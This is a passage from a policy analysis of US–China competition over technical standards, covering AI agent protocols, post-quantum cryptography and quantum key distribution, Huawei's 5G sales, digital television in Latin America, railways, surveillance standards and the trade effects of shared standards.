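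Much of the fragmentation in AI standards has nothing to do with China. Europe could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as it stood, because that standard helps an organisation manage risks in light of its own objectives, while the EU's AI Act is meant to protect the public's health, safety and rights from harm caused by a particular product. European drafters have therefore been writing a separate standard for quality management. Faveri and colleagues cite a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and describe companies as unsure which of the many frameworks to follow.

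NIST publishes voluntary guidance, including the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which covers similar topics to ISO/IEC 42001 but does not lead to a certificate. It is also adapting its catalogue of computer security controls to AI, including controls on where training data comes from and whether anyone has tampered with a model. NIST's testing centre, CAISI, measures the dangerous abilities of models directly, so one US agency both writes guidance and tests models.

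The ITU's member states also discussed AI in Doha in November 2026, at the conference that re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin. According to IT-Online, the 179 states present agreed to promote secure and interoperable AI, support international AI standards and help developing countries build skills. These instructions cover the ITU's next four years of work, and engineers in its study groups will have to turn them into specifications. The wording is broad enough for the United States and China to accept without giving anything up. The agreement offers China's developing-country partners the training they want, much as WAICO does, and the United States can still prefer standards that industry writes elsewhere.

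### Protocols for AI agents

Incompatible standards for AI agents could soon affect ordinary users. To book a trip, for example, a customer's agent needs common formats for finding an airline's agent, learning what that agent can do, proving that it is acting for the customer, exchanging messages and operating a payment tool.

American companies released the most popular protocols for connecting AI models and agents before any formal standards body had finished one. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools and data, in November 2024. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents communicate with each other. Both companies later handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have all added support for MCP, so in practice Chinese developers already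 use an American market standard.

The mirror committee is writing a seven-part series on the same subject.

| What agents need | Main American effort | Chinese document, as SESEC lists it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | NIST's work on agents | Parts 2 and 3, identity codes and identity management |
| A description of abilities | A2A | Part 4, agent description |
| A way to find and talk to other agents | A2A | Parts 5 and 6, discovery and interactions |
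| Use of tools | MCP | Part 7, tool invocation |

The Chinese documents are only technical guidance for now, but experts told SESEC's observers that the documents could become voluntary national standards or, where warranted, mandatory ones. Incompatible message formats would be more of an inconvenience than a barrier, because a fairly simple program can translate between them.

Identity would be harder to translate. If a Chinese registry issues codes to agents and an American bank does not trust the registry, converting a code to another format won't help. Deciding who may vouch for an agent is partly political, and NIST and the Chinese committee are both in the early stages of working on it. Agent standards seem most likely to divide over this question.

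### Two defences against quantum computers

Most of the leading post-quantum methods rely on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One such problem starts with a secret list of numbers, *s*. The owner publishes a table of random numbers, *A*, and the list *b* = *As* + *e*, where *e* is a list of small random errors and all arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock. School algebra would recover *s* from *A* and *b* if there were no errors, but nobody knows a practical way to do it with them when the lists are long enough.

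A designer can make *A* completely random, which gives an "unstructured" lattice, or build it from blocks that follow a pattern. In the structured method that NIST chose, the first row of each block determines the other 255, so a block contains 256 independent numbers instead of 65,536. This structure makes the method much faster and its keys much smaller. At the middle security level, a public key takes 1,184 bytes, compared with 15,632 for FrodoKEM, a well-known unstructured method. But an attacker might be able to exploit the pattern.

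Quantum key distribution (QKD) relies on physics to detect eavesdropping. In the original version, the sender encodes each bit of a key in a single particle of light, using one of two settings chosen at random. The receiver also chooses a setting at random to measure each particle. Afterwards they compare settings openly and keep only the bits for which their settings matched, about half of the total. An eavesdropper who intercepts the particles has to guess the settings and send on replacements, which makes about a quarter of the kept bits wrong. The two sides find these errors by comparing a sample of the bits, and then discard the key.

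Quantum key distribution (QKD) needs special equipment and, over long distances, a chain of relay stations that users must trust. QuantumCTek, a leading Chinese supplier, told investors in December that wider use would require much larger networks, according to Reuters' *Chinese cybersecurity stocks surge amid growing fears about data security*. QKD also doesn't verify who is at the other end. NEC and IBM Japan combined it with post-quantum cryptography in a demonstration, and the two ends still used one of NIST's signature methods to identify each other, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. A country that invests in QKD therefore still needs standards for algorithms.

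### NIST's standards and China's competition

In 2016 NIST asked cryptographers worldwide for post-quantum methods, and it published its first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which lets a recipient check who signed a message, both use structured lattices. SLH-DSA is also a signature method, but it relies on hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly. In 2025 NIST also chose a backup for ML-KEM that uses error-correcting codes.

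Chinese researchers took part in this American process. Wang's *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo* notes that LAC, a design mainly from a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, reached the second round. It also credits Jintai Ding, of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China, as a co-inventor of ML-KEM. Ding was not on the team that submitted ML-KEM, but NIST took a licence on a patent for his earlier work so that people could use the standard without fear of a lawsuit.

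China opened its own competition in February 2025, about eight years after NIST's. The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards, which runs it, invites foreign entries and public criticism and may modify the winning designs, according to its presentation *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026). The programme will eventually replace all Chinese civilian ciphers, including those that quantum computers threaten much less. In March 2026 a leading expert predicted that China would have national post-quantum standards within three years (Chen, 2026, *China likely to have standards for post-quantum crytography in 3 years*).

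The institute published 119 proposals in September 2026, and they came under attack at once. *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026) counted 104 public findings in three days. On the first day, an AI-assisted search found programming errors, which designers can usually fix. On the second, researchers broke five of the designs themselves. After two months, a team from Ding's university and Tampere University in Finland had compiled 556 findings, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). Competitions are meant to expose failures at this stage, and NIST's process does so too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a further American signature standard. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review, but its designers withdrew it 17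 hours after the public disclosure, according to qtonicquantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*.

The research is therefore quite international, but countries are increasingly choosing their own standards. China has several reasons to want its own. Chinese officials probably remember that in 2014 NIST withdrew a method for generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had planted a weakness in it. Some Chinese researchers also distrust NIST's mathematics. Fine Day Radio's *China Expected to Set New Encryption Standards Within 3 Years, Expert Predicts* quotes Wang Xiaoyun, a prominent cryptographer at Tsinghua University, saying that structured lattices suffer "some degree of security degradation" and unstructured ones mostly do not.

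A national standard can later become an international one. The institute's presentation lists five current Chinese ciphers that ISO and IEC have accepted. One of them, ZUC, became a Chinese industry standard in 2012 and entered an ISO/IEC standard in 2020. But ISO and IEC publish several ciphers for the same purpose, so acceptance only gives users another option. Their security subcommittee, SC 27, has been preparing to add ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and a third method in the same way.

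### The quantum committees

ISO and IEC created a joint committee for quantum technology, JTC 3, in January 2024, with a British secretariat and a South Korean chair. It covers computing, sensing and communication, while encryption algorithms remain with SC 27. Before JTC 3 existed, a Chinese convenor led a working group on quantum computing that produced an international vocabulary for the subject. The vocabulary is another foundational document, though drafting definitions probably gives less influence than drafting a reference architecture. JTC 3 is too new to have produced much for the two countries to fight over.

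China has been more active on quantum key distribution (QKD) at ITU-T, along with South Korea and Japan. ITU-T published its first standard on QKD networks in 2019, and from that year until 2021 a Chinese scientist co-chaired an ITU group on quantum networks with an American and a Russian. The ITU suits this work because telecoms operators run the networks. China also has the largest QKD network to draw on, including a link of about 2,000 kilometres between Beijing and Shanghai, and has its own national QKD standards.

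The United States has little reason to compete over standards for quantum key distribution (QKD), because the NSA does not recommend QKD for protecting national security systems. As with surveillance cameras, China has gained a strong position in a field that the United States largely left alone. The two countries are splitting over which technology to rely on, and a different vote at the ITU would not have changed that.

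### What the lattice findings put at risk

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices written by an internal version of its model Claude. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some sufficiently large structured-lattice problems in far fewer steps than experts had thought possible.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of independent cryptographers, explains why this algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The number of steps it needs grows "quasi-polynomially" with *n*, the size of each block. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises an exponential count of 2ⁿ steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², but raises a quasi-polynomial count of *n* to the power log₂ *n* only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. The algorithm's full formula has other large factors, however, and at the smallest sizes in NIST's standards the attack would need far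 more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need fewer operations and are still hopelessly impractical. NIST's methods also gain strength by adding blocks, with *n* fixed at 256, so nobody would strengthen them by increasing *n*, the change that would help this attack most.

CIRG nevertheless thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the theory behind them. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling its work "a limited signal" that structured lattices could prove weaker in future. This partly supports Wang Xiaoyun's preference, but it is far from showing that China, which has not yet chosen any algorithms, will choose better ones.

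NIST (2026) replied on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster. It is also reconsidering how long the older methods can safely stay in use. NIST promised to retire them earlier but gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. Important federal systems already have until the end of 2030 to change how they agree on keys and until the end of 2031 to change their signatures, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

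Much depends on a few encryption algorithms and on NIST, the agency that maintains them. Nine large American companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, promised on 2 December to support the change to post-quantum encryption across the internet. If someone broke ML-KEM, one of these algorithms, banks, governments and phone users in many countries would be exposed at the same time. NIST's capacity is also limited. One official told CyberScoop that the agency had made its progress on encryption "in spite of" recent staff losses.

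Wide use of a standard also helps by attracting people who look for flaws. Ding's laboratory in China announced that it had cracked a reduced version of ML-KEM's underlying problem with 16 consumer graphics cards, according to XJTLU. Such tests help everyone, including American users, judge how much security margin the full standard has.

### What separate standards would change

Suppose two encryption methods each have an independent 5% chance of failing over some period. If the whole world uses one, there is a 5% chance that everyone is exposed. If the United States uses one and China the other, each country's own risk is still 5%, but the chance that both are exposed falls to 0.25% and the chance that at least one is exposed rises to almost 10%.

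National division therefore limits how far the damage spreads without making either country safer. A hybrid protects users better because it combines keys from two methods, and an attacker has to break both. In the example, its users face a risk of 0.25%. Two lattice methods would offer less protection than this calculation suggests, since one discovery might weaken both. CIRG recommends hybrids of methods with different mathematical foundations, and wants NIST and other bodies to standardise a wider variety.

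Separate standards could still give the world more well-tested alternatives if China publishes its winning designs and foreign researchers keep trying to break them. The costs would fall mostly on companies that operate in both countries. On 20 November a Chinese committee published a draft standard on encryption for critical infrastructure such as energy, transport and finance, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). If the final rules require Chinese algorithms, a foreign supplier will have to build, test and certify its products twice.

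The internet would probably not split. When two computers open a secure connection, they first agree on a method that both support, and engineers have already published a way to use China's current ciphers in that exchange. Software can include American and Chinese algorithms if somebody maintains both. NIST (2025) has encouraged designers to make algorithms easy to replace, which would help both in supporting the two sets and in responding if an algorithm were suddenly broken.

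Countries can also mix algorithms from different sources. VietNamNet's *Việt Nam công bố 3 dự thảo tiêu chuẩn mật mã* reports that Vietnam published three draft national standards in October, two of which use ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The third is a Vietnamese signature method that draws on the design behind SLH-DSA, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Le Vietnam avance ses pions dans la cryptographie post-quantique*. NIST's rules also let a federal system combine a key from an approved method with one from an unapproved method, so an American agency could in principle use ML-KEM together with a Chinese algorithm, though one seems very unlikely to do so.

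## Whether standards change the technology other countries choose

Vietnam could choose American encryption algorithms over Chinese ones because the United States and China use different methods. A country buying a 5G network has no such choice of standard, since Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia all build to the same 3GPP standard. Japan banned Huawei and Hungary let it in, but both countries' 5G networks follow that standard. Huawei's success in writing the standard therefore cannot by itself explain why some governments let the company build their networks and others don't.

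This is a problem for the argument that Western countries must lead standards bodies, which depends on the claim that other countries adopt a technology at least partly because it is the standard. The claim is easiest to test where countries had to choose between incompatible standards, as with digital television. In 5G, a lead in writing the standard could help a supplier only indirectly.

### From the standard to the sale

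There are three plausible indirect routes:

- **Patents and cost.** A company that owns essential patents can trade licences with other owners instead of paying them, so its equipment may cost less to make.
- **Earlier products.** A company that proposed a technique may have equipment ready before its competitors do.
- **Reputation.** A ministry or operator that can't easily judge the engineering may take a long list of approved contributions as a sign of quality.

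If a manufacturer with no patents would owe royalties worth 4% of the price of its equipment, a competitor with enough patents to trade might owe nothing and could charge 4% less. But Ericsson and Nokia also own many 5G patents, so this advantage does more to keep new companies out than to help Huawei against its main competitors. Releasing products earlier also gives only a limited advantage, because every company in 3GPP can read the drafts and start designing before the standard is finished.

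All three effects should show up when suppliers bid for a contract, as a lower price, an earlier delivery date or a better technical score. But they would be hard to separate from other causes. Huawei, for example, could also offer a low price because it has large factories, cheap engineers or state-backed finance.

### Which countries accepted Huawei

*The US Way or Huawei?* by Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023) is the broadest statistical study of these decisions. They scored the position, as of 15 October 2021, of each of the 70 largest economies for which the choice was open, excluding the United States and China. They relied mainly on news reports, usually three or four per country, and checked the results against other research.

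| Score | Position on Huawei's 5G equipment | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full use without apparent restrictions | 18 | Hungary, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Thailand |
| 2 | Open approach, with future use likely | 23 | Austria, Brazil, Pakistan, South Korea |
| 3 | Considerable restrictions, or major operators avoiding Huawei | 23 | Germany, India, Malaysia, Vietnam |
| 4 | Full ban | 6 | Australia, Japan, Sweden, United Kingdom |

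The researchers tested three explanations from international relations. In the first, countries respond to how threatening they find China, which depends on their own strength and their distance from it. In the second, countries that rely on the United States for protection follow its wishes. In the third, countries accommodate whichever power they trade with most.

They used an ordered logit model, which suits scores that have an order but no fixed distance between them. For each point *m* on the scale, the model assumes that

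log(odds of scoring above *m*) = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … − *τ*ₘ

where each *x* is a characteristic of the country, each *b* is the weight that the data give it, and *τ*ₘ is the threshold for that point. A positive weight means that the characteristic goes with a more restrictive position. Raising *x* by one unit multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b*.

| Characteristic | Weight (standard error) | Effect on the odds of a more restrictive position |
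|---|---|---|
| Size of economy (logarithm) | 0.503 (0.219) | Doubling it raises them by about 42% |
| Military spending | 0.038 (0.015) | Higher spending raises them |
| Distance from Beijing | −0.013 (0.056) | No clear effect |
| Capital within 6,000 km of Beijing | −1.100 (0.703) | No clear effect |
| US ally or strategic partner | 1.048 (0.608) | About 2.9 times as high, on weaker evidence |
| US troops in the country (logarithm) | 0.283 (0.107) | Doubling them raises the odds by about 22% |
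| US share of arms imports | 0.018 (0.008) | Ten more percentage points raise them by about 20% |
| China's share of imports | −0.082 (0.012) | Ten more percentage points cut them by about 56% |
| Five other measures of trade with China or the US | −0.038 to 0.015 | No clear effect |

The percentages for doubling assume natural logarithms, which are the usual choice.

The number of US troops in a country made the largest difference to the model's predictions. With other characteristics at their averages, a country with the fewest US troops had a 44% predicted chance of using Huawei freely and a 2% chance of banning it. A country with the most troops had a 5% chance of using it freely and a 25% chance of banning it. An alliance with the United States had a smaller effect, reducing the chance of free use from 41% to 20% and raising the chance of a ban from 2% to 6%. The chance of free use was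 31% for a country that bought no American weapons and about 8% for the country most reliant on them.

Christie and colleagues conclude that reliance on American protection explains these decisions best, and that trade matters little. The first conclusion is plausible, since American officials had threatened to reduce intelligence sharing with countries that used Huawei. But the evidence for ranking the explanations this way is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The researchers tested each explanation in a separate model, so the result for US troops does not account for a country's wealth. The model based on economic size, military spending and distance also fitted the data better than the one based on American ties. Its log likelihood, a measure of fit on which numbers closer to zero are better, was −106.7 for 70 countries, compared with −111.4 for 68. Richer countries may have rejected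 Huawei more often because they could afford to pay more for Ericsson or Nokia.

Trade may matter more than the researchers suggest. If the published weight is right, the odds of a restrictive position are less than half as high for a country that gets 25% of its imports from China as for a similar country that gets 15%. However, the published figures seem to contain a mistake. The printed standard error would make the trade result the most certain in the study, but the researchers describe it as one of the less certain ones. The table also lists five thresholds, while a four-point scale has only three. The weights may therefore come from a six-point version that the researchers ran as a check, with similar results.

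The study did not measure participation in standards bodies, so it can't show that participation was unimportant. Comparing countries also could not have detected the effect of Huawei's own record in 3GPP, because that record was the same whichever country was buying. The study does show other good explanations for the pattern, and anyone who credits standards with Huawei's sales needs to rule them out first.

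All three explanations have many exceptions. Thailand and the Philippines are American treaty allies, and both used Huawei freely. Vietnam is not an American ally and borders China, but its operators mostly avoided the company. Vietnam and Malaysia were both in the restrictive group in 2021, but both later joined WAICO.

### Decisions since 2021

Some countries soon changed position. In March 2022 Türk Telekom signed an agreement with Huawei to develop Turkey's 5G network, and two months later Canada moved to ban Huawei. The largest changes since then have been in Europe, where the European Commission wants to make its advice against Chinese suppliers legally binding.

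Germany is preparing restrictions that would effectively exclude Huawei and ZTE from mobile networks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Germany to ban Chinese telecom gear from 5G networks*. Regulators plan to classify 5G base stations as highly sensitive for the first time. Portugal renewed its 2023 restrictions in October 2026 and requires operators to keep replacing sensitive equipment, according to Telecompaper's *Portugal renews 5G network security restrictions*. Spain, by contrast, will keep Huawei in its mobile networks, although Spain and Germany are the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese suppliers, according to El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei mientras que España decide* (2026). Spain also awarded Huawei a €12 million contract in 2025 despite a warning from the European Commission, according to ETN's *EU kieltämässä Huawein ja ZTE:n laitteet kriittisistä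 verkoista*.

Germany and Spain are both NATO members that host American troops, and both got a score of 3 in 2021, so their ties to Washington can't fully explain why they now disagree. The 5G standard explains none of the disagreement. Governments that restrict Huawei cite trust in the supplier. China's commerce ministry replies that they are stretching the idea of national security and should respect "technological neutrality" (quoted in Xinhua, *China voices serious concern over certain EU countries' ban on Chinese equipment*, 2026). Neither side claims that one company follows the 5G standard better than another.

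Technical standards would matter more if governments judged equipment by testing it, because a ban based on a company's nationality makes the tests largely irrelevant. In 2021 Chile was prepared to buy from any company that met its technical standards for cybersecurity. Magenta Telekom, an Austrian operator, wants the EU to use "objective certification" instead of banning companies based on their country of origin, according to Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines as certain EU countries move* (2026). Under such a system, whoever wrote the security tests could affect which suppliers passed.

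The European debate also shows that operators can be locked in to a supplier even when everyone uses the same standard. Drei, another Austrian operator, is installing a new core network from Ericsson, but says that large-scale replacement of its existing equipment at several thousand mobile sites would take years and cost several hundred million euros. An industry estimate puts the cost for all European operators at up to €40 billion. Operators have an interest in high estimates because they may want compensation or more time. Still, replacement is difficult because manufacturers sell base stations as integrated systems, and one company's parts do not always work inside another's. An operator therefore can't count on replacing half a Huawei base station with Ericsson parts, even though the common standard lets a phone connect to any network.

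### Digital television in Latin America

Digital television is a better test than 5G because a television built for only one broadcasting standard could not receive broadcasts in another. By the early 2000s a government could choose the American standard (ATSC), the European one (DVB) or the Japanese one (ISDB), and China introduced a fourth in 2006. The ITU recognised all four, so its approval gave none of them an advantage.

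In *Digital Television Broadcast Adoption In Latin America*, Tech and Walters (2010) expected countries to choose the successor to their old analogue television system or follow existing political ties. Of the four decisions they compared, only Mexico's fitted this expectation well. García Leiva (2011), in *International policy preferences, technological standard-setting and digital television*, covered more of the region and followed the contest between standards for longer.

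| Country | Digital standard | Main reasons in the two studies |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | American, 2004 | Trade and television production tied to the US; long involvement in developing the standard |
| Brazil | Japanese with Brazilian changes, 2006 | Broadcasters' support, reception on phones, promises of investment and technology |
| Colombia | European, 2008 | Cheaper receivers, suitability for the terrain, offers of technical and financial help |
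| Chile | Japanese-Brazilian, 2009 | Better reception, economic reasons, neighbours' choices |
| Uruguay | European in 2007, then Japanese-Brazilian in 2010 | European aid at first, then fear of isolation from its neighbours |

Brazil's decision mattered most because of the size of its market. The government wanted television to work on mobile phones. Broadcasters liked the Japanese standard because it would let them reach phones without going through telephone companies, and the telephone companies opposed it. The communications minister, Hélio Costa, had once worked for TV Globo, the country's biggest broadcaster, which supported the Japanese standard.

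All three competitors lobbied hard. A US government agency set aside $150 million for American companies to invest in Brazilian information technology, while executives from Nokia, Philips and Siemens argued for the European standard. Japan offered technology transfer, help developing a semiconductor industry and up to $500 million in finance, according to TV Technology's *Brazil adopts Japan's digital TV standard*. Japan also waived some royalties and let Brazil change the standard. Brazilian engineers added newer video compression and their own software for interactive programmes.

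In this case Japan's ownership of the standard did help, because it let Japan offer to waive royalties and invite the buyer to redesign the system. But American and European companies could have made similar offers for their own standards, so ownership alone does not explain the result. The concessions also reduced what Japan gained. If a country has to give up royalties and help build foreign factories to get its standard adopted, adoption may bring in much less money than the case for Western leadership assumes. The White House's full-stack AI exports could face the same problem.

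Brazil then helped persuade its neighbours. It sent joint missions with Japan to undecided countries, according to ITU-AJ (2016), a Japanese association that supports the ITU's work. Its diplomats also promoted what *Digital TV*, from Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls the "Japanese-Brazilian standard". The Government of Japan reports that 13 Latin American countries had adopted it by September 2016. Japan's aid agency sent a specialist to Peru for two years to help put it into use.

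Each adoption made the next one easier because neighbours with the same standard could share programmes, engineers and a larger market for receivers, which lowered prices. In Chile, a technical study recommended the European standard, but the government chose the Japanese-Brazilian one after Brazil, Peru and Argentina had adopted it. Uruguay dropped the European standard before regular broadcasts began, a decision President José Mujica called geopolitical.

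Mexico is the best example of a country that took part in developing a standard and later adopted it. It had been involved in the American television standard for 15 years before adopting it. But Mexico also made televisions for the American market, exported programmes to Spanish speakers there and shared a long border across which signals travel. It would very likely have chosen the American standard even if no Mexican engineer had attended a meeting. Its participation may have resulted from the same ties.

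Neither study shows how much each reason mattered. Tech and Walters had more than one person interpret the evidence and looked for reasons those people agreed on, but they chose Brazil and Colombia partly because those countries' decisions were surprising. They warn against using their list to predict other countries' choices. García Leiva also found it hard to weigh the influences against each other, though she thinks governments and companies drove the decisions together. She found no clear connection between the standard a country chose and how fast digital television spread there.

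### China's television standard

China's broadcasting standard, now called DTMB, spread to a smaller and more scattered group of countries. Laos, Cambodia, Pakistan, East Timor and Cuba chose it. Forrester (2013) noted in *Cuba adopts Chinese TV standard* that Cuba was the only country in the Americas to do so. Colombia had tested the Chinese standard alongside the others but picked the European one.

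In Cuba and Pakistan, Chinese money came with the standard. Presidents Raúl Castro and Hu Jintao signed an agreement on television equipment in July 2012, and in June 2013 China donated 57,000 decoder boxes worth $5.25 million, or about $92 each. The record comes from AidData's *Chinese Government provides grant for Digital Television Project*, part of a database of Chinese development finance. Pakistan received help at every stage:

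- In 2015 China gave RMB 700,000, about $125,000, for a feasibility study, according to AidData's *China government grants RMB 700,000 for the feasibility study of Digital Terrestrial*.
- By 2018 ZTE had built a pilot station in the hill town of Murree with another Chinese grant, described in AidData's *China provides grant for Pilot Project Of Digital Terrestrial Multimedia Broadcast (DTMB)*.
- In February 2022 China committed RMB 157 million, roughly $25 million, to the main project, according to AidData's *Chinese Government provides RMB 157 million grant for Digital Terrestrial Multimedia Broadcast*.

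A government that pays for the feasibility study, the pilot and the equipment doesn't need much influence in a standards body. But the funding records don't show why Cuban or Pakistani officials chose China's standard. Both countries already had close relations with China and might have chosen its standard with less funding, or none. Still, much as in Brazil, a foreign government offered them a standard as part of a larger package.

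### TD-SCDMA at home and abroad

China had tried something similar with TD-SCDMA, its own 3G mobile phone standard, which came from the state-linked company Datang and the German company Siemens. The ITU accepted it in 2000 as one of several 3G standards. Foreign operators had little reason to want it, because the European standard already had more suppliers, a wider choice of phones and better prospects for roaming.

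Beijing could still create a market at home for TD-SCDMA, China's own 3G standard, but no large market followed abroad. The government waited until January 2009 to issue 3G licences, then gave the TD-SCDMA licence to China Mobile, the country's largest operator. Its two smaller competitors received licences for foreign standards. China Mobile signed up around 200 million 3G customers within five years, but it had trouble offering popular foreign phones. Apple did not sell an iPhone for China Mobile's network until January 2014.

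TD-SCDMA is good evidence that a state can impose a standard on a company it owns, but also evidence against the idea that formal international approval makes other countries adopt a technology. China did better in the next generation, when 3GPP included a related Chinese-backed version of 4G in the common LTE standard. Operators in Japan, India and elsewhere used that version, partly because manufacturers could support both versions in the same phone. Being part of the common standard probably helped it spread. But foreign operators could buy the equipment from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung as well as from Huawei and ZTE, so its spread did not determine which companies sold it.

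### Standards along the Belt and Road

The Chinese government says that by June 2023 it had signed 107 documents on standards cooperation with 65 national standards bodies and with international organisations. The count alone doesn't show how much influence China has, because such documents can commit the two sides to anything from translating standards or exchanging information to recognising each other's certificates. A researcher would have to check other countries' catalogues and laws to learn how many Chinese standards they had adopted, and even a standard listed in a catalogue may have no users.

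The evidence from railways is firmer, because a line has to be built to some specification. In 2015 Indonesia chose China over Japan to build a high-speed line from Jakarta to Bandung, after the Chinese side offered to proceed without an Indonesian government guarantee. The line uses Chinese technology because the builder supplied it. Financing did much to decide who won the contract, so a Chinese seat on an international railway committee would have made little difference.

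A buyer with strong rules of its own can accept Chinese financing without adopting Chinese standards. China is financing much of the railway between Budapest and Belgrade, but EU rules apply in Hungary, so Chinese companies had to meet the European standard for train control systems to do the work. Most African and Asian buyers don't have a market the size of the EU behind them, so they are in a weaker position to insist on a standard.

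It is reasonable to fear that these buyers will then be locked in to Chinese suppliers for spare parts, signalling and later extensions, but there are few well-documented cases. To show lock-in, a researcher would need evidence that a railway had looked for another supplier and found none, or that it was paying clearly more than a similar railway with several suppliers. Contracts are often secret, and many of the lines are too young to have needed major replacements. The Mombasa–Nairobi line, for example, opened only in 2017.

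Researchers would also need to separate the effect of the standard from the effects of debt and training. A railway that owes money to a Chinese bank and employs engineers trained in China may keep buying Chinese equipment even if a European company could supply it. The best-documented switching costs are those of European mobile operators, which use a standard that Western companies helped to write.

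### Who buys surveillance systems, and why

Critics worry about the surveillance standards that Chinese companies wrote at ITU-T partly because other countries might adopt them. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy, and other commentators have repeated the claim. It is plausible, because a country with few engineers may find it cheaper to use an international standard than to write its own. But people who make the claim seldom name a law or a tender that requires one of the disputed standards.

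Timing is a serious problem for the claim that standards change the technology other countries choose. ITU-T approved some of the most criticised standards in 2019. In September of that year, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment reported in a survey that Chinese companies were already supplying AI surveillance technology to 63 countries. Most of those purchases must have come before the standards. Ecuador began building a national camera and emergency network with Chinese equipment and loans around 2011. Kenya hired the operator Safaricom in 2014 to build a police communications and camera system in Nairobi and Mombasa, and Safaricom used Huawei equipment. Kenya was responding to crime and terrorism, including an attack by gunmen on a Nairobi shopping centre the year before.

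Feldstein thought cheap loans helped Chinese companies sell surveillance systems to governments that could not otherwise afford them. He also found that American companies supplied the technology to 32 countries, and that many liberal democracies used it. Demand for surveillance therefore doesn't depend on Chinese standards, or even on Chinese suppliers.

Sales may influence standards, rather than the other way around. Companies that had already sold camera systems around the world went to the ITU and described the kind of system they sold. If their sales shaped the standards, a researcher who found that users of Chinese cameras also followed the ITU texts would be seeing a result of earlier purchases rather than their cause.

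The standards could still affect later decisions. When a city expands its system, officials may copy an ITU text into the tender to save work, and if that text fits existing Chinese products, it could put other bidders at a disadvantage. A government might also point to the ITU to make a controversial system look respectable. Researchers could test for these effects by collecting tenders from before and after 2019 and checking which cite the standards.

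### Shared standards and trade

Economists have better data on whether standards affect trade. In *No double standards*, Schmidt and Steingress (2022) studied voluntary standards in 26 countries, including China, from 1995 to 2014. They counted a standard as harmonised when the importing country's standards body released a document that the exporting country had released in the same year or earlier. They compared trade in products that had gained a shared standard with trade in products that had not.

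Their main equation is

log *X*ᵢⱼₖₜ = *β* *h*ᵢⱼₖₜ + fixed effects + error

where *X* is the value of country *i*'s exports of product *k* to country *j* in year *t*, and *h* goes up by one in each year when the two countries harmonise a standard for that product. The fixed effects remove other influences, such as a boom in demand for the product in the importing country, or a trade agreement between the two countries. The estimate of *β* was 0.00585, which means that one more year with harmonisation raised exports by about 0.59%. Ten would raise them by about 6%.

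This small effect adds up because harmonisation is common, affecting about 42% of the trade flows in the data each year. Schmidt and Steingress estimate that harmonisation accounted for 5% to 13% of the growth in trade among these countries. Tariff cuts contributed far less, though tariffs fell only slowly in this period.

Companies might have pushed for shared standards in markets that were about to grow anyway, which would make the standards look more effective than they were. The researchers checked for this in several ways. They found no unusual growth in the four years before a product's first shared standard. They also looked separately at European standards, which national bodies must adopt and which a single company would find harder to control. The effect was similar, at 0.73%. Finally, they predicted a country's harmonisation from what its neighbours did, which a company at home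 is unlikely to have lobbied for. This gave a larger but less precise estimate.

In French customs records, only exporters in the top quarter by size sold significantly more, by about 1.1%, and the number of exporters did not clearly increase. This makes sense if meeting a standard has a fixed cost, because a large company can spread that cost over more sales.

So shared standards do seem to affect what crosses borders, which is some support for officials who care about them. The study says much less about a contest between China and the United States:

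- It does not record who wrote a standard. About 95% of the adoptions in the data involved documents from international or regional bodies, and only 5% involved a standard that began in one country.
- Any exporter that builds to a shared standard can benefit. A common 5G standard helps Ericsson to sell in Brazil as well as Huawei.
- Nearly 63% of the estimated gain came from trade between European countries, and only 1% from trade among emerging economies, the group that included China, Brazil and South Africa.
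- The data end in 2014, before much of the growth in China's participation.

A rise in trade also does not show that a government has chosen China as a partner. Thousands of companies might buy more Chinese valves because the threads now fit. Nor does higher trade show dependence, since a standard that makes one supplier's valves fit usually makes its competitors' valves fit too, so buyers can switch more easily. By contrast, a government's choice of a single network supplier may barely change trade figures but affect the country's security for a decade.

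### How to test the effect of participation

A convincing study would compare contracts, not countries. For each contract, researchers would record which suppliers bid and how much each had contributed to the relevant standard before the bidding began. They could give bidder *j* for buyer *i*'s contract in technology *k* a score:

*U*ᵢⱼₖ = *β* *S*ⱼₖ + *γ* *C*ᵢⱼₖ + *a*ᵢⱼ

Here *S* is the supplier's contribution to the standard, *C* covers the price, finance and delivery date in its bid, and *a* is the buyer's general liking for that supplier. The scores would determine each bidder's chance of winning in the same way as in Baron and Kanevskaia's model of how engineers become chairs.

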